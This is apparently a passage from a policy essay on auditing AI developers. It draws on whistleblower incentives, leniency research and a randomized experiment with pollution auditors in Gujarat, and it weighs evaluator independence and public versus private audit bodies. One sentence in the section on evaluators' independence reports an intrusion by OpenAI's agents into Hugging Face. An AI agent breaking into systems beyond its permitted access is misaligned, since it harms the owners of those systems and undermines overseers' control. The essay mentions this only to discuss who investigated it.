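A developer's rivals have the clearest interest in exposing it. They have the skills to test its public model, and they could give the regulator prompts that led it to give dangerous help. They also have reason to exaggerate, so the regulator would have to repeat their tests. And if several developers have similar problems, each may avoid accusing the others for fear of being accused in return. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which some people considered unlikely to happen because the companies compete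 fiercely.

The Danish numbers themselves don't apply to AI developers. Researchers can measure average behavior across tens of thousands of taxpayers, but a regulator may face only half a dozen large developers, each with its own lawyers and way of keeping records. One of them could behave very differently from the average.

### Whistleblowers

Employees know more about a false answer than any outside witness, and they don't necessarily share the company's interests. Suppose each employee who knows about a lie has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With four such employees, the chance that at least one reports it is about 7.8 per cent, which is enough to deter the $100 million lie if the company expects the maximum EU fine. With 20, the chance is about 33 per cent.

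These figures are only illustrative, because real employees influence each other. Some own shares and would lose money if the company paid a large fine. Others may fear for their careers in a small industry. But the calculation suggests that requiring frequent commitments to the log has another benefit, because a lie would then take more people, each of whom could become a whistleblower.

Angelucci and Han study employees who take part in corporate crime. The regulator promises those who report it a lower penalty than they would expect if they stayed silent. This makes the offence more tempting, since employees can escape some of the punishment by reporting it later. But Angelucci and Han find that the promise lets the regulator deter more wrongdoing without more audits. If employees are indifferent to risk, the best policy is to fully pardon those who report.

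They also consider employers that monitor their staff and report what they find. In this case, they favor partially reducing the employer's penalty and giving employees leniency. In the worked question, the engineer who ran the program could report the true count without fear of prosecution, and the developer would pay a reduced fine if it came forward. Each would know that the other might report first, which would make it harder for them to keep the true count secret.

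Such an offer won't reach people who never learned the number. It also can't protect an employee who was the only one to know it, because the company could easily guess who had spoken. Regulators should therefore let employees point them to the right records, so that an audit can establish the facts without relying on the employees' word.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor can also have a reason to misreport. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happened when factories no longer chose and paid their auditors.

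Dishonest auditors could already lose their licence, and the rules limited how long an auditor could work for one factory. But a factory could shop around for a lenient auditor. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors frequently didn't take all the measurements they reported.

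The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. A randomly chosen 233 entered the new four-part system, and the other 240 kept the old one.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
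- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers make unannounced checks at a sample of factories under the old system. The results for airborne particles show how auditors had made factories appear to be just within the legal limit. The table gives the share of readings between 75 and 100 per cent of that limit.

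| | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particles, but the independent checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in 20. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better people.

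The factories' average pollution also fell under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator's threats were credible, since about one factory in ten had lost its water or electricity at least once in the year before the study. The AI Office, by contrast, began to use its powers only in August 2026, so developers have had little chance to learn what would follow an unfavorable audit.

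The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also argue that the parts support each other. For example, higher pay without checks could have given auditors more money for the same false reports.

The old system closely resembles the White House accord, under which each AI company hires its own auditor. A regulator could copy most of the alternative by charging developers a fee, paying auditors from the pooled fees and choosing who audits whom. Checking the auditors would be easier than in Gujarat, where smoke changes from day to day, because a committed conversation stays the same and two auditors should see exactly the same text. Rechecking 20 per cent of a sample of 190 conversations would mean rereading 38, which would take about three hours.

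Random assignment would be harder to apply to AI evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all doing similar work, but few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and they specialise in different risks. An evaluator may also need months to understand one company's systems, so changing evaluators often would waste expertise. The regulator could keep the main evaluator in place for several years and randomly assign a second one to recheck part of its work.

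### The dispute over evaluators' independence

Some White House officials and AI executives think existing AI safety and benchmarking groups are too close to the companies they examine, according to Curi. Critics have singled out people at METR, which helped investigate the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Some critics object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good.

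METR says it takes no funding from the companies that build the most advanced models, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. These are good answers to the claim that OpenAI bought a favorable report. AI companies and safety officials also point out that the research community has always been small and that former employees are well suited to the work. But this means that many evaluators have friends, former colleagues or future employers at the companies they assess.

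Refusing developers' money removes only part of the problem found in Gujarat. Evaluators also need access, and developers currently decide who gets it. An evaluator might worry that a developer won't invite it back after a harsh report. Its financial independence is more convincing when it also has a legal right to return.

The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. The White House favors letting the industry find ways to police itself, and one official told Curi that the leading companies have the most expertise. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, but an auditor that depends on paying clients has much the same incentives as auditors had under Gujarat's old system, even if it is distant from the AI safety movement.

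In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit systems in other industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. They found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing when the possible harm is large or uncertain, the information is sensitive, and claims are expensive to verify. For example, American officials are heavily involved in every stage of certifying aircraft, but leave private auditors to collect and judge evidence about the security of radio devices.

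Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms could audit company governance and security under public supervision, with the public body choosing the auditor from a pool. Their comparison of industries describes how the work is divided but doesn't measure which arrangement produces the most accurate audits. The Gujarat experiment provides better evidence on accuracy, and it supports having someone other than the company choose the auditor.

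Stein and colleagues estimate that a public auditor in a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees, and they suggest funding it through a mix of public money and industry fees. Government auditors can also have conflicts of interest, since officials may want to protect a national champion or hope for a job at a developer. The regulator should therefore have another body recheck some of its auditors' work, as the independent colleges did in Gujarat.
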